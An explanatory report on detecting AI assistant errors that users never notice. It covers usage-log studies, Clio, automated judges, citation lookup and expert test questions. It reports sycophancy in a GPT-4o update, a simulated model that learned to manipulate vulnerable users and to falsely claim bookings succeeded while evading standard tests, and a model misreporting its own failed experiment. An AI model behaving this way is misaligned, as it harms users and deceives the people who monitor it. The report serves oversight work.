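Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count the failures that users do not react to. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing what they wrote. Potts and Sudhof took the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit requests, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest.

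They labelled these conversations in two stages. In the first, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) checked each conversation turn by turn for 63 signals, 50 about the assistant (such as a factual error) and 13 about the user (such as frustration). In the second, Opus 4.6 used only a summary of these signals to label whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

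| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible (no reaction from the user) | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible (the user reacted) | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed (the user reacted to some problems and not others) | 5,557 | 9% |
| All failures | 62,557 | 100% |

A monitoring system that looks for complaints and other overt signs could flag up to 21% of failed conversations. Potts and Sudhof conclude that it would catch just 12% of failures, which is slightly too pessimistic because the user also reacted to something in the mixed conversations. The system could flag those too, though it would miss part of what went wrong in them.

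The three most common kinds of invisible failure were the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what she needed; the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant answers a different question from the one she meant; and the "confidence trap", in which she accepts a wrong answer that the assistant stated confidently. Users don't notice the failure in a confidence trap, but they may notice it in a walkaway, so the 79% cannot be read as the share of failures that users overlook.

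The labels are uncertain. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of conversations when both read the summaries, and on 86% when both read the full conversations. But two readers of the same summary tend to reach the same verdict, even if the summary is wrong. The models agreed only moderately on whether an answer contained any factual error (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

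A bigger problem is that 63% of the conversations contained only one message from the user. A complaint would have needed a second message, so nearly every failure in these conversations would count as invisible. In conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share was 50%. If all the failures in one-message conversations counted as invisible, the published figures imply that those conversations accounted for about 36,000 of the 49,000 invisible failures, or 73%. Some of the users in those conversations were misled, but others will have seen that the answer was useless and tried a search engine.

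The 50% figure is still high, and it better reflects how people behave when they stay in a conversation. But applying it to everyone would be a mistake, since many people write a second message because the first answer was poor.

Potts and Sudhof also tested whether newer models fail in the same way. They had four newer models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, answer 2,000 of the one-message conversations afresh. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The vast majority of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no users replied to the new answers. The rerun is evidence that models have improved, but it can't be used to judge whether users have become better or worse at objecting.

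Even the size of the improvement is unclear. If only 41.7% of the one-message conversations in the main sample had failed, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail to produce the overall failure rate of 63%, which is hard to believe.

### Which users complain

A follow-up paper, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), used about 27,000 WildChat conversations to compare users by how skilfully they worked with the assistant. Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. But the most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent, partly because the most fluent users attempted harder tasks.

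Multiplying these figures gives a less dramatic result. Invisible failures occurred in about 21% of the least fluent users' conversations and 14% of the most fluent users'. Visible failures occurred in about 3% of the least fluent users' conversations and 38% of the most fluent users'. A provider that counted complaints would conclude that it failed its most fluent users about 13 times as often as its least fluent ones, and would probably focus on the wrong group.

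The comparison is partly circular because a model judged users' fluency from the same conversations and counted pushing back against the assistant as one sign of fluency. Fluency is also different from knowing the subject. A lawyer who has never used an assistant would count as a beginner, but she could still spot an invented case.

In the original study, visible failures were most strongly associated with conversations about software development, where users can run the code. Potts and Sudhof suggest worrying more about subjects with few visible failures, since users may not be finding the errors there.

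### When users approve of being misled

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used Clio, a tool that summarises conversations in groups to protect users' privacy. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were spying on them. In others, it wrote users' messages to romantic partners in full, and the users sent them.

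A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on health, but less than 1% on software development.

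Sharma and colleagues then analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the average thumbs-up rate for all rated conversations with the rate for risky conversations and the rate for conversations in which the user showed signs that the harm had already happened.

| What was distorted | Approval when there was a moderate or severe risk | Approval when there were signs that it had happened |
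|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

People who had sent messages written by the assistant sometimes came back and said things such as "it wasn't me" and "I regretted it instantly". Their low ratings suggest that people can come to regret what they first approved once they see the consequences. But the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, so low ratings were to be expected. They would have missed most people who acted on the assistant's advice and were content with the result, or who never mentioned it again.

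The ratings for distorted beliefs are more troubling. Some of these users had ended relationships, lost money or confronted supposed conspirators, yet even these harms did not lead them to give negative ratings. Most still believed what the assistant had confirmed, and someone convinced of a falsehood has no reason to press thumbs-down on the conversation that convinced her.

The study does not show how the same users would have rated a better answer. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and a risk of distortion does not mean that harm occurred. People in distress may also rate any sympathetic conversation highly. Still, approval of these conversations was higher than average, and it should have been lower if users had found them objectionable.

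### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version told users what they wanted to hear, a behaviour called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

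Ratings and tests then failed to reveal the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results with those of the old one, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It released the model on the basis of the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision.

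The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up.

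Within days, user complaints exposed a fault that ratings had helped to create and that A/B tests had missed. This is only weak evidence that users are good at detecting faults in general, because this one was unusually easy to notice. Users needed no medical or legal training to recognise flattery, which turned up in conversations on all sorts of subjects, and they remembered how ChatGPT had talked the week before. With 500 million people using it each week, even a tiny share of users complaining produced many complaints.

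Suppose the update had instead made ChatGPT slightly worse at checking drug interactions, without changing its tone. Only people who asked about their medicines would have been affected, and few of them would have known the right answer. A provider that waited for complaints over the weekend would have seen none, and might have concluded that the release had gone well.

### Misleading only the people who fall for it

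Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in a simulation that training on user ratings could produce a much less noticeable failure. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one scenario, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. The researchers made 2% of the users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging them to give in, while the other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to identify the vulnerable users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice.

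In another scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to rate the assistant lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about the booking but started talking users out of their trips.

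Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, it scored no worse than the original model. Average ratings would not have revealed the harm either, because the users the chatbot harmed were pleased with it.

The experiment is two years old and involved no real users. The researchers wrote the vulnerable users' traits into the conversations, which made these users easier to single out than real people would be. Although the experiment does not show that any commercial assistant behaves this way, it shows why an analyst should break results down by type of user as well as by subject. If an assistant always fails 2% of its users and never fails the rest, its overall failure rate is 2%, which could easily be mistaken for random error.

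### Alerts and samples

An alert sends a case for prompt review. It is justified when a single message contains information that the user was in a position to know and that could indicate serious harm. Most other signals are too common or ambiguous to justify an alert, so reviewers should read only a sample of them.

| Signal in the log | Response | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A user reports an injury, a financial loss or a missed deadline after following advice | Alert | Find the original answer, then check whether other users received the same advice |
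| A user says that a doctor, lawyer or official contradicted the assistant | Alert | Have an expert decide who was right |
| A correction names a specific error on a high-stakes subject | Alert | Check the fact, since the user may be mistaken |
| A retry produces contradictory advice on a high-stakes subject | Alert | Check both answers and ask the question several more times |
| Corrections, retries or abandonment rise sharply after an update | Alert on the rise | Compare conversations from before and after, subject by subject |
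| A thumbs-down without a comment, a rephrased request or a single abandoned conversation | Sample | Look for repeated faults and discard matters of taste |
| A thumbs-up, thanks or no reaction | Sample | Check the answer as if the user had said nothing |

Reviewers may want to skip the last row because conversations with some sign of trouble seem a better use of their time. The benefits charity from the planted-error example can work out how this choice affects the number of errors found. Of every 1,000 answers, 50 were wrong, and users objected to 15 of the wrong answers and 190 of the right ones. If an adviser has time to read 200 conversations a week and reads only those with objections, she will find about 15 errors. If she reads 100 with objections and 100 without, she will find about 12.

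The adviser finds roughly three fewer errors a week, but she sees some of the 70% of wrong answers that drew no objection. These take her longer to check. An objection may tell her where to look, but when a conversation ends with thanks, she has to know the benefit rules well enough to find the mistake herself.

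## Checking answers without relying on users

There are four ways to check a whole service's answers without relying on signals from users. Experts can read a sample of conversations, an automated judge can grade all of them, software can check some claims against records, and experts can send test questions to the live service.

| Procedure | When to use it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
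| Expert review of a random sample | To estimate how often the assistant fails | Rare failures |
| Expert review of a risk-weighted sample | To find serious failures with few reviewers | Failures on subjects that seemed safe |
| Automated judge | To choose conversations for experts to read | Errors that the judge would make too |
| Lookup | When answers cite sources, laws, doses or deadlines | Omissions, and real sources that do not support the claim |
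| Test questions | After every update, for known risks | Problems nobody thought to ask about |

### What ordinary monitors detect

Online services already have automated monitors, but most check only whether the service is running. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, which count any fault in the service as an incident, whether or not it harmed anybody. A typical monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would not detect an assistant wrongly telling a woman on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe, because the call itself succeeds.

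This is the source of the earlier figure that people, including engineers as well as customers, reported 38.3% of incidents. In other cloud services, they reported only 13.7%. Of the alarms that monitors raised about AI services, 11.0% were false, compared with 3.8% for other services. Part of the difference may be because 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview.

The 38.3% figure does not measure the share of harmful answers that monitors miss. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied more closely, only 14.5% involved bad output, such as poor answers or faulty content filters. The rest were slowdowns and failed deployments. The researchers note that users often report bad output. But wrong answers that neither a monitor nor a person noticed never entered the records, so the study cannot show how many there were.

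### Reading a sample

A random sample is the most trustworthy way to estimate a failure rate, because it does not depend on guesses about where the failures are. The sample must come from all conversations, including very short ones. Two experts should grade each answer independently, without seeing the user's rating. They should also record how serious each error is and which part of the system caused it. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording both for assistants that companies use internally.

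The difficulty is the number of conversations they have to read. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,300 conversations, the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The chance of meeting at least one in n random conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/1,300)ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one failure reaches 95% at about 3,900 conversations. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one expert 650 hours, or about four months of full-time work. She should expect to find three failures, which is enough to learn that the problem exists but not to measure how often it occurs. Estimating the rate to within a quarter of its true value would take about 80,000 conversations.

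By the same calculation, if the expert reads 3,900 conversations and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,300. A very large service could still have tens of thousands of failures a day at a rate that low.

Experts also make mistakes, which matter most when real failures are rare. If a reviewer wrongly faults 1% of sound answers, she will report about 39 false errors among the 3,900 conversations, along with the three real ones. A second expert therefore has to check every reported error. If the two disagree, a third can decide, but the disagreement is worth recording because the rule may be unclear. An assistant that states an unclear rule with complete confidence has arguably made an error, even if one of the experts agrees with it.

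A risk-weighted sample makes better use of the experts' time. Suppose 1,000 of the benefits charity's 10,000 weekly conversations are about appeals, which claimants can lose if they are given the wrong deadline. An adviser who can read 200 conversations reads 150 about appeals and 50 of the other 9,000. She finds 15 errors in the first group and two in the second.

Dividing 17 by 200 gives an error rate of 8.5%, which is too high because she deliberately read a larger share of the riskiest conversations. Each appeal conversation she read stands for 6.7 conversations and each of the others for 180, so the correct estimate is 100 errors on appeals plus 360 on other subjects, or 4.6% of all conversations. This estimate is imprecise, since one more error on the other subjects would have added 180 to the total. The weighted sample is good for finding dangerous advice on appeals, but it provides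 little information about the other subjects.

### Grading every conversation with a model

An automated judge can read every conversation at a small fraction of the cost. Two numbers describe how well it works. Sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and specificity is the share of sound conversations it leaves alone. If p is the true failure rate, the share of conversations flagged is

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

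Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true failure rate is 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%, so 100,000 conversations would contain about 1,280 failures. The judge would flag about 1,030 of these along with 1,970 sound conversations, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

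The estimate depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated failure rate (3% flagged, sensitivity 80%) |
|---|---|
| 97% | 0% |
| 97.5% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 2.5% |

If the judge's specificity is 97%, false alarms alone would account for a 3% flag rate. A provider that knows the specificity only to within a percentage point or two cannot tell a service with no failures from one that fails in 2,500 of every 100,000 conversations. Readers can therefore learn very little about the failure rate from a dashboard that reports "3% flagged" without the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

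Measuring specificity precisely takes so many expert checks that it may be better to use them another way. The table compares three uses of 3,000 checks, assuming that the true rate is 1.3% and the experts are always right. The second row also assumes that the judge's sensitivity is already known exactly.

| How the experts spend 3,000 checks | Likely range of the estimate (95%) |
|---|---|
| Reading random conversations, with no judge | 0.9% to 1.7% |
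| Reading sound conversations to measure the judge's specificity | 0.6% to 1.9% |
| Reading 600 flagged and 2,400 unflagged conversations | 1.1% to 1.5% |

In the last row, the experts can calculate the overall failure rate without knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity. They multiply the share of failures among the flagged conversations by 3%, multiply the share among the unflagged ones by 97%, and add the results. The judge helps by concentrating failures in the small flagged group. But reviewers who read only that group would miss the roughly 260 failures in every 100,000 conversations that the judge didn't flag.

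Large services can't review every conversation they flag. At 100 million conversations a day, a 3% flag rate produces three million daily alerts. Sidhu and colleagues warn that sorting and confirming large numbers of alerts is a growing burden on staff, and that more sensitive detection adds to it.

### Do judges agree with experts?

A judge's rate of agreement with human graders, which vendors often report, is nearly useless when failures are rare. If 1.3% of conversations are failures, a judge that passes everything catches none of them but still agrees with a perfect expert 98.7% of the time. The judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity agrees only 97.8% of the time, even though it catches four-fifths of the failures.

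Studies with more evenly matched outcomes are more informative, though they tend to concern the quality of work rather than harmful advice. An unsigned note, *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, reports 66% agreement between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5, compared with 71% between the experts themselves. The grader comes close to the experts' rate, but that rate is low. If two experts disagree about 29% of cases, a judge trained to copy one of them will often contradict the other. It is safer for a deployer to begin with questions on which experts nearly always agree, such as whether a dose exceeds the maximum.

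RAND, a research organisation, warns that existing AI judges can depart from expert judgement, particularly in scientific and safety-critical subjects. Users most need someone else to check the answers in these subjects. RAND turned to automated grading because expert grading is slow and expensive. It compared five ways of having models grade work against a marking scheme, using four sets of work that experts had already graded.

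Agreement between two models, such as those that labelled conversations for Potts and Sudhof, is no substitute for agreement with an expert, because both models may be wrong.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge model may share the assistant's errors, especially if both are versions of the same model. If the assistant has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the judge has probably learned it too and will approve the answer. In the experiment in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, models said whether they had written a given summary and, separately, rated its quality from one to five. They tended to favour their own summaries.

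A model may favour its own work because that work is better, so the clearest evidence of bias comes from cases where people have already judged the other work to be better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks involved research and design, so the size of the bias may differ for answers to patients or tenants. But the models included the strongest available in November 2026, so greater ability alone has probably not removed the problem.

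*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests in which GPT-6 Astra overlooked its own mistake. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the other models' abilities. A judge with the same misunderstanding would have found the write-up consistent.

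Shared errors also distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose a tester plants obvious errors and finds that the judge catches 95% of them. If the judge flags 3% of conversations and has a specificity of 98%, the formula gives a failure rate of 1.1%. But if the judge catches only 40% of the assistant's real errors, the true rate is 2.6%. The tester should measure sensitivity on errors that experts found in the assistant's own conversations.

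Using a judge model from another company may help, although models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and so may make the same mistakes. Giving the judge a reference document is probably more effective. A judge given the warfarin leaflet only has to detect that the answer contradicts it, rather than recall the drug interaction from training.

### How Clio summarises conversations nobody reads

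Expert review means that strangers read conversations about illnesses, debts and marriages. Removing names is only a partial remedy, because the details of a benefits claim may identify the claimant to somebody who knows her. Clio, the tool that Sharma and colleagues used, lets Anthropic study conversations without showing them to its analysts. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

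1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Each question is called a facet. Software works out simple facets, such as the number of messages, without a model.
2. Clio converts the answers to one of these questions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into groups, or clusters.
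3. A model looks at examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. Clio arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, into a hierarchy with a few dozen broad headings at the top.
5. Analysts browse the titles, descriptions and sizes of the clusters on a map or a tree.

Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of its answers about each conversation and out of the cluster descriptions. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters.

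Clio is cheap to run, at an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. In a test with 19,476 invented conversations, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But this test measured only how well Clio sorts conversations by topic. A cluster about drug interactions would contain the warfarin answer together with hundreds of correct ones, and an analyst couldn't tell from the cluster's title that one of them was dangerous. The analyst can add a facet for whether the answer was right, but the model would then be acting as an automated judge and would have all the same weaknesses.

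Minimum cluster sizes can also hide new errors. If such an error has misled only three people, Clio either discards their cluster or merges them into a larger one, where the error is no longer visible. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very serious ones, and that it cannot prove that something is absent.

Anthropic relaxes these rules when it looks for misuse. In safety runs it drops the minimum sizes, can trace results to individual accounts, and lets a few authorised employees read conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy. It found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines this way. As described, the exception covers only users who break the policy, so a user who followed it and received bad medical advice would have given no cause for her conversation to be flagged.

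Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. It compared the classifiers' flags with Claude's ratings and found clusters of conversations where the two differed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged combat statistics from the fantasy game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Because the comparison used Claude's ratings as the standard, it could not reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers shared.

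### The pilot with outside researchers

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its usage data: a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies human information processing, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the groups' write-ups for privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that would help people misuse Claude, but could not otherwise influence the findings.

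The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such tasks to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. If that is right, an unnoticed error could matter in a large share of conversations.

But the finding depends on Claude's answers to the researchers' questions, and Anthropic reports that badly worded questions lead to conversations being put in misleading categories. These errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. Anthropic's analysts reword their questions over several weeks to address this. The outside groups could not, because every new set of results needed another privacy review.

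The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public, instead of on Claude's traffic. WildChat contains more casual and creative writing, so some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it strongly suspected its wording was at fault.

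According to the appendix, such errors arise when a question requires an answer for every conversation, because Claude will supply one even without evidence. For example, if asked about users' attitudes to running, Claude might infer that a user who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because she prefers to sit still. Similarly, if asked what the assistant did wrong, Claude will report a fault in every conversation unless "nothing notable" is a possible answer. The cluster descriptions can then exaggerate the fault, for example by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice".

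Anthropic therefore advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. The original validation found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster, but it covered only topics, not judgements about the assistant's behaviour. For counting, Anthropic recommends questions with fixed categories.

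METR partly worked around the lack of correct answers to compare against. It asked Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, and found that the estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. Similarly, a researcher studying wrong medical answers could test her questions on conversations that doctors had already graded, and calculate the questions' sensitivity and specificity before using them on the real data.

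Specialists at Imperial College London tested the privacy protections by trying for two weeks to identify users from the results. They failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will also hide more of the rare failures. The pilot left out business customers, so it could not have revealed problems in an assistant that a bank or a charity had built on Claude.

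### Looking claims up

Software can check some claims against records, without an expert or a judge. It can extract a court case, a journal article, a maximum dose or a filing deadline from an answer and search for it in the relevant database. A person then checks any claims without a match, since a misspelt title can make a real article look invented.

The largest published example concerns scientific papers rather than conversations. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, searched biomedical papers for references to articles that do not exist. They checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, in about 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The rate rose steeply, as Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers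 in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

News reports describe a twelvefold increase, but these figures imply a tenfold one. The larger number presumably counts references rather than papers.

These papers all had authors who were supposed to know the literature, and many had also passed peer review. Yet software found thousands of nonexistent references that everyone involved had missed, which suggests that lookup can detect errors even when experts are careless. Librarians also encounter such references when readers ask for articles that do not exist.

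Lookup at this scale has to be extremely accurate. If the software had wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000, it would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications reported. The researchers therefore compared each title with its identifier, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, as Particle.news' *Lancet Audit* explains.

The true rate could be higher. The researchers checked how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they had missed. They also left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology points out, and an invented article may well lack one. The audit could not establish the cause, which might be a paper mill (a business that sells fake research) or deliberate fraud rather than an author's trust in an assistant.

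Topaz and colleagues observe that a reference implies both that the source exists and that it supports the claim. Looking up a reference tests only whether the source exists. An assistant that cited a real article on ibuprofen as evidence that the drug was safe with warfarin would pass, even if the article contradicted this. Mohammad Hosseini, a researcher at Northwestern University, says that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem than invented ones and that we are far from being able to detect them (Price, 2026, *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis*).

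Checking may be more feasible for short answers. Once a lookup has found the source for a claim, an automated judge can compare the claim with the relevant passage, and an expert can check a sample of the judge's verdicts. This is easier than judging the claim from memory, but it does not catch omissions. If an assistant lists only three of the four benefits a claimant could apply for, every statement in the answer may still be true.

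### Putting test questions to the live service

Experts can also act as users. They write questions they know the answers to, ask them of the public version of the assistant and grade the replies. This doesn't require access to users' private conversations, so an outside organisation can do it without the provider's permission.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists, rather than users, check AI assistants' answers about news. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found significant problems in 45% of answers, the headline figure in beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. That figure includes problems with sources as well as inaccuracies. Library Learning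 Space reports that 31% of answers had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sources.

A deployer can copy the method, including the detailed list of errors in the toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study. The list separates invented sources from wrong attributions, and also covers an overconfident tone and excessive sensitivity to how the user words a question. Separate categories matter because a lay reader can spot a missing link but probably not a wrong attribution.

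The results are more than a year old and should not be applied to today's assistants. They already showed some improvement over those of an earlier BBC study from February 2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared.

Test questions are especially good at detecting a change in the error rate. If an update doubled the share of wrong benefits answers from 5% to 10%, the charity would need about 430 graded answers from before the update and 430 from after to have an 80% chance of noticing. If it relied on users' objections instead, it would need about 100,000 answers each time. Expert grading is expensive, but the experts can reuse the questions and the list of correct answers until the rules change.

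Test questions should sound like those of real users. An adviser would mention a claimant's age, savings and housing costs, but a claimant may write only "can i get help with rent". An assistant that answers the adviser perfectly may guess at an answer for the claimant instead of asking for more information. Testers should borrow the wording of real messages, with permission, and ask each question several times because the answers vary. They should also keep some questions secret, so that the provider cannot improve its score by fixing only the answers to questions it has seen.

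No set of test questions covers every risk. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Reading random conversations is one way to learn what to ask. When the charity's adviser finds a new kind of error in her weekly sample, she can turn it into ten test questions and put them to every later version of the assistant.

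## Librarians, advisers, clinicians and courts as detectors

Users sometimes take harmful AI answers to librarians, advisers, clinicians or courts. These expert intermediaries can catch errors that the users could not have noticed, even without any monitoring by the provider.

### Why an intermediary notices

Intermediaries know more about the subject than the people they help. If a client tells a benefits adviser that she has three months to appeal, and the limit is one month, the adviser will correct her straight away.

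Some errors look plausible even to experts, but intermediaries often discover them when they act on the assistant's answer, for example by ordering an article or filing a claim. AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References*, guidance for staff of a Canadian library chat service, describes a user who wanted an article from a 2009 issue of the *Journal of African American Studies*. The journal, issue and author were real, but the article did not exist. A librarian discovers this by trying to fetch the article.

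Librarians, advisers, clinicians and courts also see many people with the same problem. In 2025, special editions of two American newspapers carried an AI-generated summer reading list that included made-up books attributed to real authors. According to 404 Media, several readers then asked Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, for the same fake titles. A single reader might have thought she had misremembered the title, but Kristan could see a pattern. These readers had got the titles from a newspaper, so no AI provider could have found their confusion in its usage logs.

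### What libraries have seen

The best-known figure comes from the Library of Virginia, which estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, as Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. Only some of those questions contain invented citations, so 15% is not the share of questions about things that don't exist. A claim circulating online that librarians waste up to 15% of their working hours on nonexistent records appears to be a garbled form of the same estimate.

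Unpublished records are the hardest to check. A published book should appear in some catalogue, but a letter or ledger may exist in only one copy, so its absence from a catalogue proves little. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a large historical archive, has the same difficulty. Its *Important notice* warns that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole archive platforms, and assures readers that a missing record does not mean the ICRC is withholding it. The notice does not give the number of requests for invented records.

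That assurance is probably needed, because some people trust the chatbot more than the archivist. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia suggests that people do not seem to believe librarians who tell them a record doesn't exist, according to Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*. In early results from its survey of libraries about AI, the Library Freedom Project similarly found that users were putting more trust in their preferred AI tool and getting defensive when staff questioned it, according to beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, which gives no percentages.

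Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, told WKAR that invented references have become harder to spot (*Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, 2026). Before ChatGPT, she could be fairly sure that a citation someone sent her existed somewhere. Now she can only explain where she would expect to find the article and that it isn't there.

A psychologist at a hospital in Sheffield could not find two references from a published paper on bowel surgery and asked the librarian, Jessica Waite, for help. Waite opened the journal issues where the articles should have been and found different articles there. She then searched for all 14 of the paper's references and found that 12 did not exist, according to Retraction Watch. The author, who had used AI while drafting, said she had submitted the wrong version and supplied a corrected list of 21 references.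 Retraction Watch could verify only four of them.

The psychologist asked about two references, and Waite found the other ten by checking the whole list. An intermediary who checks only what she is asked about will underestimate the problem.

The journal's reviewers had missed all 12. Such misses are apparently common. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references and found that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of them. The *Lancet* citation audit also found thousands in published papers. Reviewers have the expertise to spot an invented reference, but they seldom need to fetch the cited article.

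Not every nonexistent reference comes from a chatbot. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, describes how someone mistook the title of an 1887 Czech paper, "O úplavici" ("About dysentery"), for its author's name. The nonexistent O. Uplavici remained in the literature until 1938. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, examines a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar and warns against assuming that a language model invented it. A count of fake references therefore measures AI failures only if librarians also find out where each reference came from.

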